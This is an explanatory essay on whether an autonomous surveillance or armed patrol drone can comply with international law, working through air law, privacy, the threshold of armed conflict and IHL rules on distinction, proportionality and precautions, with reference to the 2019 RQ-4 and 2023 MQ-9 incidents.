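# Can an autonomous surveillance drone be made to obey the law?

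## The patrol drone and the terms of the question

A surveillance drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries cameras and other sensors over an area and sends back what they record. Most drones carry no weapon and do surveillance or civilian work such as mapping and aid delivery, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones in armed conflict from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). No treaty bans armed drones as such. The ICRC, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, treats them as legally comparable to helicopters and other crewed aircraft, and holds that a pilot on the ground has the same duties as a pilot in a cockpit.

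That comparison assumes that the pilot is in contact with the aircraft, which is often doubtful over a modern battlefield. Jamming can cut both the radio link and the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate. Some drones can now keep flying without either by using onboard cameras and image recognition, according to an October 2026 explainer in Outlook India. A few also seem to choose targets. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, operators sent the drone towards the station, and its onboard software then chose the exact target, probably the propane tanks. The wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to running AI programs. The account comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic examiners, and Russia has not publicly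 confirmed it.

Whether law can still govern a drone that nobody is flying at the moment that matters depends heavily on what the drone carries, what its software may do on its own, and what it is flying over. Working through a single case helps keep those details fixed.

### A patrol over a disputed strip

The patrol drone is an invented example. It flies the same surveillance route every day over a border strip that two states claim. At first it carries only cameras, but its owners later arm it.

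*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, provides the setting. It describes an imaginary "Sigma war" between two states, Alpha and Beta. LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems. The Delta Corridor, a belt of market towns, roads, railways and irrigation works, runs across the border between the two states. The number of civilians there rises and falls, and neither side controls it. The airspace above is part of a contest zone with "overlapping claims", where both sides often have poor information about who is flying. The region is contested both because its control is disputed and because a drone there cannot count on radio or satellite signals.

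Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote 43 scenarios, each with a list of legal questions, and deliberately left governments to work out the answers based on their own weapons and orders. Their template excludes missions that only gather intelligence, so the unarmed half of the patrol has no counterpart among the scenarios. An unarmed drone can still break the law, for example by violating rules on national airspace.

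On each pass, the patrol drone repeats the same loop. It normally uses satellites to find its position and steer along its route. Without them, it relies on motion sensors, whose error grows the longer they run uncorrected, and on matching the ground below against stored images. Meanwhile, visible-light and heat cameras record whatever passes beneath. Recording needs no radio. Software then classifies the objects in the images, giving each a label and a confidence score ("truck, 0.93"). An analyst on the ground sees the same picture and can overrule the label while the radio link works, but the software's label stands if the link fails.

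The next step is to choose whether to keep to the route, circle for a better look, turn for home or, once the drone is armed, fire. An operator can make that choice as long as signals get through. If they stop, the choice depends on instructions written before take-off. In the last step, the drone reports or acts. Jamming prevents it from reporting, so the recordings stay on board until the link returns or the drone lands. The drone can still act, because it needs no radio signal to release a weapon unless its designers require one.

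Engineers call it a lost link when a drone loses contact with its ground station. The aircraft can still navigate, sense, classify and follow its stored instructions, but there is no longer an analyst to correct a mistake or an operator to refuse an instruction.

Four events on the patrol put pressure on different parts of the loop.

- A fighter pilot from the other state flies alongside and orders the drone out of airspace that both states claim.
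- The drone loses its radio link and its satellite position close to a boundary that it must not cross, and so can no longer be sure which side it is on.
- A truck carrying armed men stops beside a market.
- One of the men is wounded and drops his weapon.

The interception and the lost link can happen to an unarmed drone as easily as to an armed one. The truck can also be a problem for an unarmed drone, because its report of "armed men, one truck" may supply the target for somebody else's artillery.

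Persi Paoli and colleagues imagined similar situations. In one of their air scenarios, Alpha sends fighters to intercept Beta's aircraft over the Delta Corridor, with civilian airliners possibly nearby. In one of their land scenarios, Alpha is securing a road that farm and market traffic still uses while enemy infantry gather at a bend. They list short engagement distances and misidentification amid civilian traffic as the main risks of an autonomous weapon on continuous patrol there. In another scenario, set in a city five years after the war, an armed reconnaissance flight goes after a gathering of insurgents whose composition nobody has fully confirmed. They repeatedly ask whether the system can detect people who are out of the fight, and whether it keeps checking during an attack in case a fighter is wounded partway through.

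The patrol is a harder case than most current uses of autonomous weapons. The ICRC reports in its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, that militaries typically use these weapons only against targets such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians, many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. An armed drone over a market town with its link jammed meets none of these conditions. The ICRC also sees practice moving in that direction, as militaries begin to use AI in target selection and make wider use of loitering munitions, which circle an area and then dive on a target.

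### Who picks the target

Under remote control, a person directs the aircraft and chooses each target, even if software steadies the flight or highlights objects on a screen. Under supervised autonomy, the system selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it in time. Under full autonomy, it does so when nobody can intervene. Soldiers and diplomats often say these arrangements have a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These labels are convenient but have no settled legal force. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that no formal taxonomy of control exists for such weapons.

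A single drone can pass through all three conditions in one flight. The operator might fly it by hand in the morning, hand over to the software at noon and watch the screen, then lose contact when jamming starts at one o'clock. Because supervision needs a communications link, an enemy in a contested region can choose when supervised autonomy becomes full autonomy, unless the designers have set the drone to hold its fire whenever it loses contact.

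The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something (heat, shape, speed, sound or a radar signal) that matches a target profile, which is a stored, generalised pattern of, for example, a type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The definition does not require AI, and it includes landmines, which are triggered by a footstep.

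The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes systems that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a target that has already been defined. It also excludes decision-support tools, meaning software that advises a human who then decides. The unarmed patrol drone therefore falls outside the definition even if it flies itself, and so does an armed one whose operator picks every target. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones seem to fall outside it as well. According to the country's defence ministry, as reported by Outlook India, the operator selects the incoming aircraft and gives the order, and the drone then chases it. If the reported findings are right, the Zaporizhzhia drone falls inside the definition, because people chose the petrol station but software selected what to hit there.

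Governments have arrived at similar wording. A UN group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS, has spent years on the elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The group's chair later told a United Nations meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. States have since given themselves two more years to develop an instrument, with no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

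Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair explained, in remarks recorded in a United Nations transcript, that the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of doing. The purpose of the design and the system's primary function are irrelevant, and the group had considered and rejected proposals framed in those terms. The patrol drone's owners therefore cannot take it out of the category by calling it a surveillance aircraft if its software can find and strike targets on its own. On the chair's reading, it also seems to make no difference whether an operator is flying it by hand on a given day.

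The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets, such as a formation the planners have identified, and a class of targets from which the system selects. "Those four trucks" is a specific group, while "military trucks" is a class, and a drone sent against that class counts as autonomous even though a human chose the class.

### The law and the orders

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, whatever technology they use. It applies only during armed conflict, so a patrol that begins in a tense peace is subject to other rules until fighting starts.

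Three rules of IHL bear most directly on an armed drone. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require an attacker to verify targets, limit civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. IHL also protects anyone who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") through wounds, capture or surrender, which may include the man who has just dropped his weapon.

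Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its forces may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. In the Sigma war, they set how certain an identification must be and when an autonomous system must abort because of electronic interference. On the road through the Delta Corridor, Alpha's troops may engage only identified enemy forces that pose an immediate threat to the route. IHL would also let them attack enemy soldiers who pose no such threat, so a drone on that road could break its orders without breaking the law.

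### Three questions that run together

People who ask whether a drone can obey the law may mean any of three things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

One question is whether engineers can keep the drone's behaviour within set limits, so that it stays behind a line on the map or never fires after losing its link. This is a technical question about control, which can be tested and hardly involves the law.

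Another question is whether those limits capture what the law demands. A drone that never strays over a boundary is under perfect control, but it will still violate a neighbour's airspace if somebody drew the boundary through the wrong valley. A rule on the use of force can fail in the same way. "Do not fire at anyone without a weapon in hand" would spare a wounded man who has dropped his rifle, but not one who is still clutching it.

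The remaining question is whether a machine can itself comply with a legal duty, as a soldier does. The ICRC holds that the duties fall on the humans who use the weapon. States and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law has to work through what people decide and do, and some of its rules expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must judge whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processing is good enough for the attack to be lawful, and they answer for the result. There is little dispute on the narrow point of who owes the duty. Under the expert group's 2025 text, IHL is binding on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines", and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

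This makes the commander's task harder. With a remotely piloted drone, she judges one truck, on one road, at one moment. If she instead sends the armed patrol drone out for six hours with a profile for military trucks, nobody will choose targets after activation. So in the ICRC's view, she has to judge at activation every strike the drone might carry out anywhere on its route during those six hours, allowing for changes she could reasonably foresee. When she activates it at ten, she is already deciding whether it may strike a truck that pulls up beside the market at four. The ICRC argues that nobody can make that judgement without strict limits on the kinds of target, the area and the duration. Whether a human can fulfil the duty therefore depends on control and on fit.

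The main disagreement is over how much of the work a commander may hand to the machine. Turkey told the expert group that, as it reads the text, references to human control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. The ICRC wants new binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask, without settling the question, whether IHL requires a human to carry out the tasks that reduce civilian harm, and "On what legal basis?"

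They also ask whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as the alternative. A human pilot would not automatically do better. The ICRC observes that many of the cheap drones that pilots now fly into targets by video have such poor cameras that the operator often struggles to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one.

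## Rules on where a drone may fly and what it may record

While the patrol drone carries only cameras, air law restricts it more than any other law. The main treaty is the 1944 *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*. Under Article 1, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory, including its territorial waters. Nearly all the rest of the convention concerns civil aircraft. Military, customs and police aircraft count as "state aircraft", and only two rules, both in Article 3, apply to them. They may not fly over another state's territory without authorisation, and governments must have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when issuing regulations for them.

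Under Article 8, an aircraft capable of flying without a pilot needs special authorisation to do so over another state. This may not cover military drones, given the exemption for state aircraft, but Deeks and Anderson (2019) cite it against one in *Iran Shoots Down a U.S. Drone*. The question matters little for the patrol, because Article 3 already requires permission.

The due-regard duty applies when officials write the regulations, before anyone takes off. The patrol drone's stored instructions do much the same job as regulations do for a human crew. If its owner programs it to climb through an airline route whenever it loses its link, the breach arguably happens during programming, before the drone flies.

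### Whose airspace

Territorial waters can extend 12 nautical miles (about 22 km) from the coast. The airspace beyond them is international, and any state may fly military aircraft there with due regard for others. States disagree about how far this freedom extends. In 2001 a US surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. The US said it had the right to fly surveillance missions over China's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles out where a coastal state controls fishing and minerals. China rejected this and detained the 24 crew, as The Conversation's *Downing of US drone in Russian jet encounter prompts counterclaims* recounts.

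Many governments also declare air defence identification zones, often far out over the sea. They ask aircraft inside the zone to identify themselves, so that their air forces have time to react. Declaring a zone does not give a government sovereignty over it. According to UA.News' *Latvia sent drones into the sky due to an unidentified drone*, South Korea scrambled fighters in late November 2026 when Russian military aircraft entered its zone and approached the island of Ulleungdo without violating South Korean airspace.

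These categories can be applied only where the limits of the territory are known. The two states disagree about where the border runs through the disputed strip, and the Chicago Convention doesn't settle the question. The drone's owner therefore has to choose a line, which might be its own claim, the rival's claim, or the line its troops actually hold. The navigation software will apply whichever line it is given as if it were settled, even if the rival sees a violation every day.

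Japan and China both claim the Senkaku islands, which China calls the Diaoyu. Deeks and Anderson report that after Chinese drones flew over the islands, Japan's prime minister approved a plan in 2013 to shoot down foreign drones that ignore warnings to leave Japanese airspace.

### The RQ-4 over the Strait of Hormuz

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4, a large unarmed surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. In a letter dated the same day, which included coordinates, Iran's Permanent Representative to the United Nations wrote that the drone had taken off at 00:14 from a base in the south of the Persian Gulf, switched off its identification equipment and flown a spying mission as far as the port of Chabahar. According to the letter, the drone entered Iranian airspace on its way back "despite repeated radio warnings", and Iran's air defences hit it at 04:05 near Kouh-e Mobarak.

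The U.S. Department of Defense's *Iran Shoots Down U.S. Global Hawk Operating in International Airspace* says the drone never entered Iranian airspace. The general in charge of US air forces in the region said it was about 34 km (21 miles) from the nearest Iranian land when the missile struck. Truthdig's *Iran Had Every Right to Shoot Down That Drone*, an opinion piece that sides with Tehran, says Iran's coordinates put the drone only eight miles off the coast, which is inside the 12-nautical-mile limit.

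The two governments also disagree about where to start measuring. A state measures its territorial waters from a baseline, normally the low-tide mark. Just Security's *The Missing Piece in US-Iran Drone Dispute* explains that Iran draws straight baselines between points along its coast, which can push the limit further out to sea, and that the US rejects them. Along parts of that coast, the two sides could agree on a drone's exact position and still disagree about whether it was in Iranian airspace. Iran's foreign minister published a map of the incident, and its legend, reproduced by The Iran Primer, lists separate lines for the baseline, the territorial waters and the flight information region. A flight information region is the airspace in which a country provides air traffic services, and it has no bearing on sovereignty.

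Foreign ships and aircraft may pass through an international strait, even where it crosses territorial waters, provided they keep moving and do no "research or survey" work. The Just Security article says that Iran could credibly liken surveillance to surveying, but that firing the missile is still hard to justify because the drone was doing nothing that resembled an attack.

Deeks and Anderson think Iran could probably shoot down the drone lawfully if it was in Iranian airspace, at least after trying to warn it. If the drone was in international airspace and doing nothing hostile, the shootdown was unlawful. They found no settled rule on warnings. States generally expect a warning before anyone fires on a crewed aircraft in peacetime, since the pilot may be lost or in distress. There is less state practice on drones. Japan tries to warn them first, while Israel and India have shot down drones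 and it is unclear whether they gave a warning.

The international lawyer Michael Schmitt, in Just Security's *Top Expert Backgrounder on Aborted U.S. Strike and Cyber Operation Against Iran* (2019), says that a state should warn an intruding military aircraft where feasible. He also doubts that destroying one uncrewed aircraft amounts to an "armed attack", the threshold at which a state may use force in self-defence. The US does not distinguish armed attacks from other unlawful uses of force, and claims the right to respond to any of them. On most states' reading, then, a state has fewer lawful ways to respond when it loses a drone than when it loses a crewed aircraft, so a rival may find the drone a more tempting target.

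### The MQ-9 over the Black Sea

The 2023 case concerned a zone that Russia had declared. On 14 March, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an unarmed US MQ-9 on a surveillance flight. According to *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), a statement by EUCOM, the US military's European command, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times before one struck its propeller. US forces then had to bring it down in the sea. JURIST's *US claims military drone downed by Russian fighter over Black Sea* (2023) reported that Russia denied any contact, blamed "abrupt maneuvering" by the drone, and accused it of breaching a "temporary airspace regime" that Russia had announced for its war in Ukraine.

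Schmitt rebuts Russia's case in Just Security's *The Russian Intercept of the U.S. Reaper and International Law*. The drone was about 75 miles south-west of Crimea, which would be international airspace even if Russia's claim to have annexed Crimea were valid. Russia's fighters could lawfully intercept the drone because they had as much right to be there as it did, but hitting it was unlawful because pilots over the high seas owe other aircraft due regard.

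Russia's zone is the hardest part. States at war may restrict flights in the immediate area of their operations, even over international waters, and the US accepts this in its military manuals. Further out, they may only warn others of danger. Schmitt thought the Russian zone was more likely a warning area, though he conceded that many of the facts are probably classified. Someone therefore has to check where the fighting is before deciding whether a drone must obey a zone that a rival announces.

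### The fighter alongside

When a state's patrol drone flies over a strip of land that another state also claims, a fighter pilot from the other state may fly up beside it and order it out. The order is lawful only if the strip belongs to the pilot's state. The drone's sensors cannot determine which state owns the strip, and its operator can only repeat the official position.

A drone's owner can decide in advance what it should do if another aircraft intercepts it. While the link works, the drone can relay the intercepting pilot's radio calls to its operator, who answers. If the link is down, nobody answers, and the pilot may well take the silence as defiance. Interceptors also use visual signals, such as rocking their wings, but these are meant for someone looking out of a window. According to Deeks and Anderson, Japan's government concluded that Chinese drones carried cameras good enough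 to pick up warnings. It is less clear whether software would understand them.

A drone that leaves when ordered to may seem to concede the claim, but its owner can repair most of that damage with a written protest, as Iran has done through the Swiss embassy in Tehran over US flights. A drone that stays may be shot down, and the 2019 incident brought the US within minutes of a major strike on Iran. Turning steadily for undisputed home airspace looks like the better default for a drone that is out of contact, although the law does not require it if the owner's claim is sound. But if the two states are already at war, the drone is a military objective, and the fighter pilot can attack it without warning.

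### Strays over Europe

In both incidents, the US meant to fly where it said it was flying, but many of the drones that have crossed into European states since 2025 probably did so without their owners intending it.

Counts of airspace violations vary with the method. Frederic Lemieux's analysis, summarised in EuroZprávy.cz's *Situace v Evropě se dramaticky vyostřila*, attributes to Russia 25 violations of NATO members' airspace in 2026 up to 20 November, compared with 18 in all of 2025 and six in 2024. Twenty of the 25 were in Romania. Yet Romanian authorities recorded more than 40 incursions in the first half of 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back*.

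In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland and forced airports in Warsaw, Rzeszów and Lublin to close. Allied jets shot down four of them. On 29 May 2026, a Russian drone hit a block of flats in Galați, Romania, and injured two people. Romania's president suggested that Ukrainian air defences had knocked it off course.

Ukrainian drones have strayed into NATO countries too. One struck a power station in Estonia in March 2026, and another exploded at an oil depot in Latvia in May (The Blaze, *Ukrainian military drone shot down over NATO country, prompting apologies*, 2026). On 19 May, a Romanian fighter on NATO duty shot down another over Estonia. A senior Estonian politician blamed Russian electronic interference, and Ukraine's defence minister apologised (Pala and Bir, *NATO confirms Romanian fighter jet shot down drone over Estonian airspace*, 2026).

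Governments have become more willing to shoot down intruders, but they don't always do so. The Kyiv Independent reported in *Russian unmanned aerial vehicle violates Polish airspace days after missile incursion* that on 22 November 2026, Polish forces had permission to bring down an intruder, presumably a Russian drone or missile, but let it leave because they feared damage on the ground. Two days later, Poland accused Russia of deliberately sending a reconnaissance drone across the border.

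Van Benthem and Schmitt, in Just Security's *Drones Over Europe* (June 2026), ask whether a state can violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force unintentionally, for example when a stray drone injures people. The answer matters because a use of force carries heavier consequences than a trespass. The general law of state responsibility does not require intent, so the answer depends on whether the ban itself, in Article 2(4) of the Charter, requires it. The article mentions no state of mind, but it forbids force "against" another state, which suggests that the force must be aimed at that state. The International Court of Justice has also looked for aim when deciding whether an armed attack took place.

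Governments have sometimes condemned accidental force as a breach of the ban on the use of force and sometimes kept quiet. After Galați, no state had accused Russia of breaching the ban, and officials spoke instead of airspace violations and recklessness. Van Benthem and Schmitt admit that governments may have held back to avoid being drawn into the war. They lean towards requiring intent but call the law unclear. Other scholars, including Marko Milanovic and Russell Buchan, think the test is objective.

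The argument gets difficult with recklessness. Russia knows that Ukrainian jamming sometimes deflects its drones towards neighbouring states. If foreseeable risk were enough to count as a use of force, Russia might be using force against those neighbours with every launch, and Ukraine might be doing the same to the Baltic states. Van Benthem and Schmitt find that hard to accept. Two of the unintended engagements they list closely fit the patrol drone: a surveillance drone that crashes and hurts someone, and an AI-enabled system that operates in circumstances its users did not envisage.

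A drone that crosses a border because of jamming is still trespassing, since Article 3 of the Chicago Convention requires permission and makes no exception for mistakes. A state can plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible or unforeseen event made compliance impossible, but the plea fails if the state had accepted the risk. A state that flies a drone along a jammed border every day would struggle to argue that the jamming was unforeseen.

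### What the camera may see

Espionage between states "violates no rule of international law" as such, in Schmitt's words, although a state can punish it under its own criminal law. The Chicago Convention lets a state ban or regulate cameras on aircraft over its territory, but not cameras on a drone that stays outside and films across the border.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 expressly permit gathering information about the enemy in wartime. They treat a spy as a person who works in secret or under false pretences, and a spy caught in the act can face trial. Soldiers in uniform who scout enemy territory are not spies. These rules fit a drone badly because it has nobody aboard to capture or put on trial, and in practice the enemy shoots it down.

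The people a drone flies over have a separate right to privacy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar guarantee. In *Peck v United Kingdom* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held that watching a public place through a camera does not by itself interfere with privacy, but that a systematic or permanent record may. The patrol drone may therefore interfere with privacy, because it records the same market every day.

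Brehm (2017) argues in *Defending the Boundary*, a study of autonomous weapons, that human rights law also continues to apply during armed conflict where the law of war does not displace it. Besides the harm from data collection, drones overhead can cause lasting fear, especially when people cannot tell whether the drones are military or humanitarian, and the ICRC notes that children's schooling and play may suffer.

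Whether these rights protect people abroad is disputed. The Covenant obliges a state to respect the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The US has long read this as excluding people outside its territory, while the UN committee that monitors the treaty includes anyone within a state's power or effective control. Filming people from 5,000 metres does not give a state control over them, and in *Banković* (2001) the European Court held that even bombing people from the air did not bring them within the attackers' jurisdiction. The court took a broader view of surveillance in *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023), which concerned British interception of the communications of people abroad. It held that the interference took place in Britain, where the agencies collected and searched the messages. Someone filmed by a drone abroad might argue the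 same about footage stored and searched in the state operating the drone, but the filming itself happens outside that state.

If the government that owns the drone claims the disputed strip as its own territory, it cannot easily deny that the people living there have rights it must respect. The more cautious course is to assume that they do.

When footage helps somebody choose a target, whoever has to verify that target may have nothing to go on except the drone's report. A report of "armed men, one truck" is of little use unless it also gives the time, the confidence score and whether an analyst checked the label. An owner who passes footage to an ally, knowing the ally will use it for an unlawful attack, may share responsibility for assisting. Sharing footage can also endanger the drone. Under the US military manual that Schmitt quotes, a neutral aircraft that sends one side information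 about the other's forces can lawfully be captured or destroyed. Schmitt would relax the rules of neutrality where one side is clearly the aggressor, as he believes Russia is in Ukraine.

The definitions used in the autonomous weapons talks leave out unarmed drones, so the requirements for unarmed flight have to come from the older law described above and from the owner's policy.

### What the unarmed patrol has to do

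Some of the behaviours below follow directly from the law, while others, such as fixed deletion dates, are practical ways to comply with it. A condition is "measurable" if software can check it from the drone's own sensors, clock or records.

| Subject | Required behaviour | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Borders | Choose the line the drone will treat as the border, and which declared zones to respect | Judgement |
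| Borders | Stay on the home side of that line, with a wider margin when the position is uncertain | Measurable |
| Identification | Broadcast identity and position near civil air routes | Measurable |
| Identification | Decide whether a mission justifies switching the broadcast off | Judgement |
| Interception | Relay radio calls to the operator, or turn steadily for home if a call comes while the link is down | Measurable |
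| Interception | Decide whether to refuse an order to leave | Judgement |
| Recording | Stop recording over listed places | Measurable |
| Recording | Decide whether the reason for watching justifies the intrusion | Judgement |
| Keeping | Delete footage on a fixed date unless a named person extends it | Measurable |
| Keeping | Decide which footage to hold for longer, for example as evidence | Judgement |
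| Passing on | Attach the time, position, confidence score and any analyst's check | Measurable |
| Passing on | Decide whether the recipient is likely to use the footage lawfully | Judgement |

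## Rules on the use of force that an armed patrol must respect

An armed patrol drone must still obey the air law that applies to unarmed drones, but its owners also need to know whom it may kill. The rules on killing differ greatly between war and peace, so the owners must first determine whether they are at war.

### Whether there is an armed conflict

IHL applies to armed conflict, which the Geneva Conventions of 1949 do not define. According to the ICRC's *How Is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024), whether one exists is a question of fact, and no government has to declare or admit to a war. Between two states, an armed conflict begins as soon as one uses armed force against the other, however brief the clash or few the casualties. A skirmish between border troops is enough, and so is an attack that the victim never answers. The force must be a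 hostile act, so force used by mistake or by a soldier exceeding his authority does not start an armed conflict.

The threshold is much higher for fighting between a state and an armed group. The group must be organised enough to sustain military operations, and the violence must be intense. Lawyers judge intensity by the number of clashes, the weapons used, the casualties and the number of civilians who flee. A single strike is almost never enough. But if a neighbouring state equips and finances the group and also helps plan its operations, the ICRC classifies the fighting as a conflict between the two states.

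The men in the truck beside the market could be the rival state's soldiers, insurgents in its pay, smugglers, or traders guarding their stock. They may look identical from above, because the differences lie in payrolls, chains of command and the record of recent clashes, which the drone's sensors cannot detect. No international authority classifies the situation, so each government has to do it for itself. The ICRC (2025) says that international law always applies, even in what some officials call a "grey zone" between war and peace, and that classification still means testing facts against established criteria.

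The threshold for an armed conflict between states is so low that the patrol itself could start one. If the rival's fighter pilot deliberately shot down the drone, that would seem to meet the ICRC's test, which covers neutralising another state's military assets. A deliberate strike by the drone on the rival's soldiers would meet it too. A strike caused by a software fault might not, but the rival could not easily tell the difference.

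Outside armed conflict, the right to life limits the use of force. The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) interprets this right, under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to mean that law enforcement officers may use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. The same restriction applies to soldiers on law enforcement missions.

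*The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* (Heyns, Akande and colleagues, 2016) states that, outside armed conflict, a drone may strike only if somebody has explored the alternatives and found them inadequate, and the target poses an imminent threat to others. Having helped to plan past attacks is not enough. The duty to look for alternatives also applies to the planning of an operation. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found that British agents had violated the right to life of IRA members they killed in Gibraltar, because the authorities could have arrested them on arrival. Since a drone cannot arrest anyone, a patrol outside armed conflict may report the truck but may not strike it, except in the rare case where one of the men is about to kill somebody and nothing else can stop him.

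Human rights law continues to apply in wartime, and Human Rights Watch (2025) stresses that autonomous weapons would be used in policing as well as on the battlefield. In practice, though, the law of war mostly determines whether a wartime killing is lawful, because the Human Rights Committee considers that killings which comply with it are generally not "arbitrary" under the Covenant. Heyns and colleagues point out that the European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, gives a closed list of grounds for killing. They advise governments bound by the convention to formally derogate for deaths from "lawful acts of war" if they want to rely on the looser rules of war.

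The drone needs a setting for peace or war, and a person with authority has to choose it. If fighting breaks out while the link is down, the setting will be out of date. A drone that stays on the peacetime setting until someone changes it may miss some lawful targets, but defaulting to the wartime setting could kill civilians. A ceasefire does not necessarily end the armed conflict, which in the ICRC's view lasts until military operations have come to a general close, but the owner may still want to order the drone to stop firing.

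### What the drone may strike

If the two states are at war when the truck stops beside the market, the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. The ICRC also regards the main rules below as customary law, which would bind states that never joined the treaty.

Article 48 allows attacks only on military objectives, and Article 52(2) sets two tests for whether an object is one. It must contribute effectively to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying or capturing it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". To apply these tests to the truck, the commander has to know who is using it and what for. The answer may change within minutes, because the men can climb out and the driver can go back to hauling melons.

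The ICRC puts great weight on how an object becomes a military objective. Military radars, tanks and warships are military objectives by nature because they contribute to the fighting by being what they are, and their status seldom changes. A bus carrying troops to the front is a military objective only by use, and it becomes civilian again when the troops get off. A hill may be a military objective because of its location, and a bridge may be one because of its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it. To recognise purpose, someone has to work out what the enemy intends.

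Deciding whether a person is a lawful target raises similar problems. An attacker may target combatants, but under Article 51(3) civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Whether a civilian is taking a direct part can depend on motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for himself, but he is a lawful target during the theft if he means to help the enemy.

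Carrying a gun does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Wood, a researcher in military ethics, defends autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review. He accepts, however, that civilians in civil wars often carry arms out of necessity. An attacker facing armed men without uniforms often has to hold fire until they act violently. Acting as a lookout or calling in mortar fire by phone can also count as taking part in hostilities, and Wood concedes that both are hard to detect.

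Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian where there is doubt. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt. The ICRC asks whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack in the particular situation, and leaves that judgement to people. The drone's confidence score is of limited help because a result such as "Truck, 0.93" measures the software's confidence that the object is a truck, while the legal doubt concerns who is using it.

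### Weighing the harm and checking again

Even if the truck is a military objective, the people around it may make an attack unlawful. The proportionality rule, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii), weighs civilian deaths, injuries and property damage only against a military advantage that is "concrete and direct". The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm, which could include illness after a strike cuts off the town's water. Whoever plans or decides on the attack has to estimate both the harm and the advantage beforehand, and both can change. The number of shoppers near the truck can double within minutes if a bus unloads there. The advantage usually changes more slowly, though a truck that matters a great deal on the eve of an assault may hardly matter a week later. The treaty does not specify how much military advantage would justify a given loss of life, so someone has to make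 a value judgement.

States disagree about how much fighting to count together when assessing the military advantage of an attack. Several, including Britain, Germany and Australia, consider the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes are connected, as when loitering munitions hit several radars to break one air-defence system. If a patrol struck six unrelated trucks over six hours, each strike would need a separate justification.

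Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and limit civilian harm, including in their choice of weapons and tactics. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible, given both military and humanitarian considerations. For the truck, feasible steps might include circling for ten minutes, asking troops on the ground for a second look, or waiting until it is back on the open road. Choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse the attacker from these steps. The ICRC argues that the law may require the attacker to use a different weapon if it would have allowed a warning or human intervention before the strike.

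Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A school bus that pulls up beside a targeted truck can make the strike unlawful seconds before the weapon is released. The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent. An operator with a working link can see the bus and call off the strike, but if jamming has cut the link, the drone's camera may record the bus without anyone knowing it is there.

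Designers could program the drone to abort whenever a new vehicle enters the blast area, which would deal with the bus but not with a truck that was already there and has just changed hands. The ICRC doubts that technical features alone can satisfy the duty, and says that instructions issued before an attack are not enough either. It wants users to be able to monitor the weapon and switch it off in time. A weapon that does not allow this should have a reliable way to destroy or disable itself, with a backup.

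### The man who drops his weapon

Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat*. This means a person who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unconscious or too badly hurt or ill to defend himself. He loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The wounded man beside the truck may be collapsing, giving up, or about to draw a pistol, and his status can change within seconds. The attacker must spare him if the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, that he is out of the fight.

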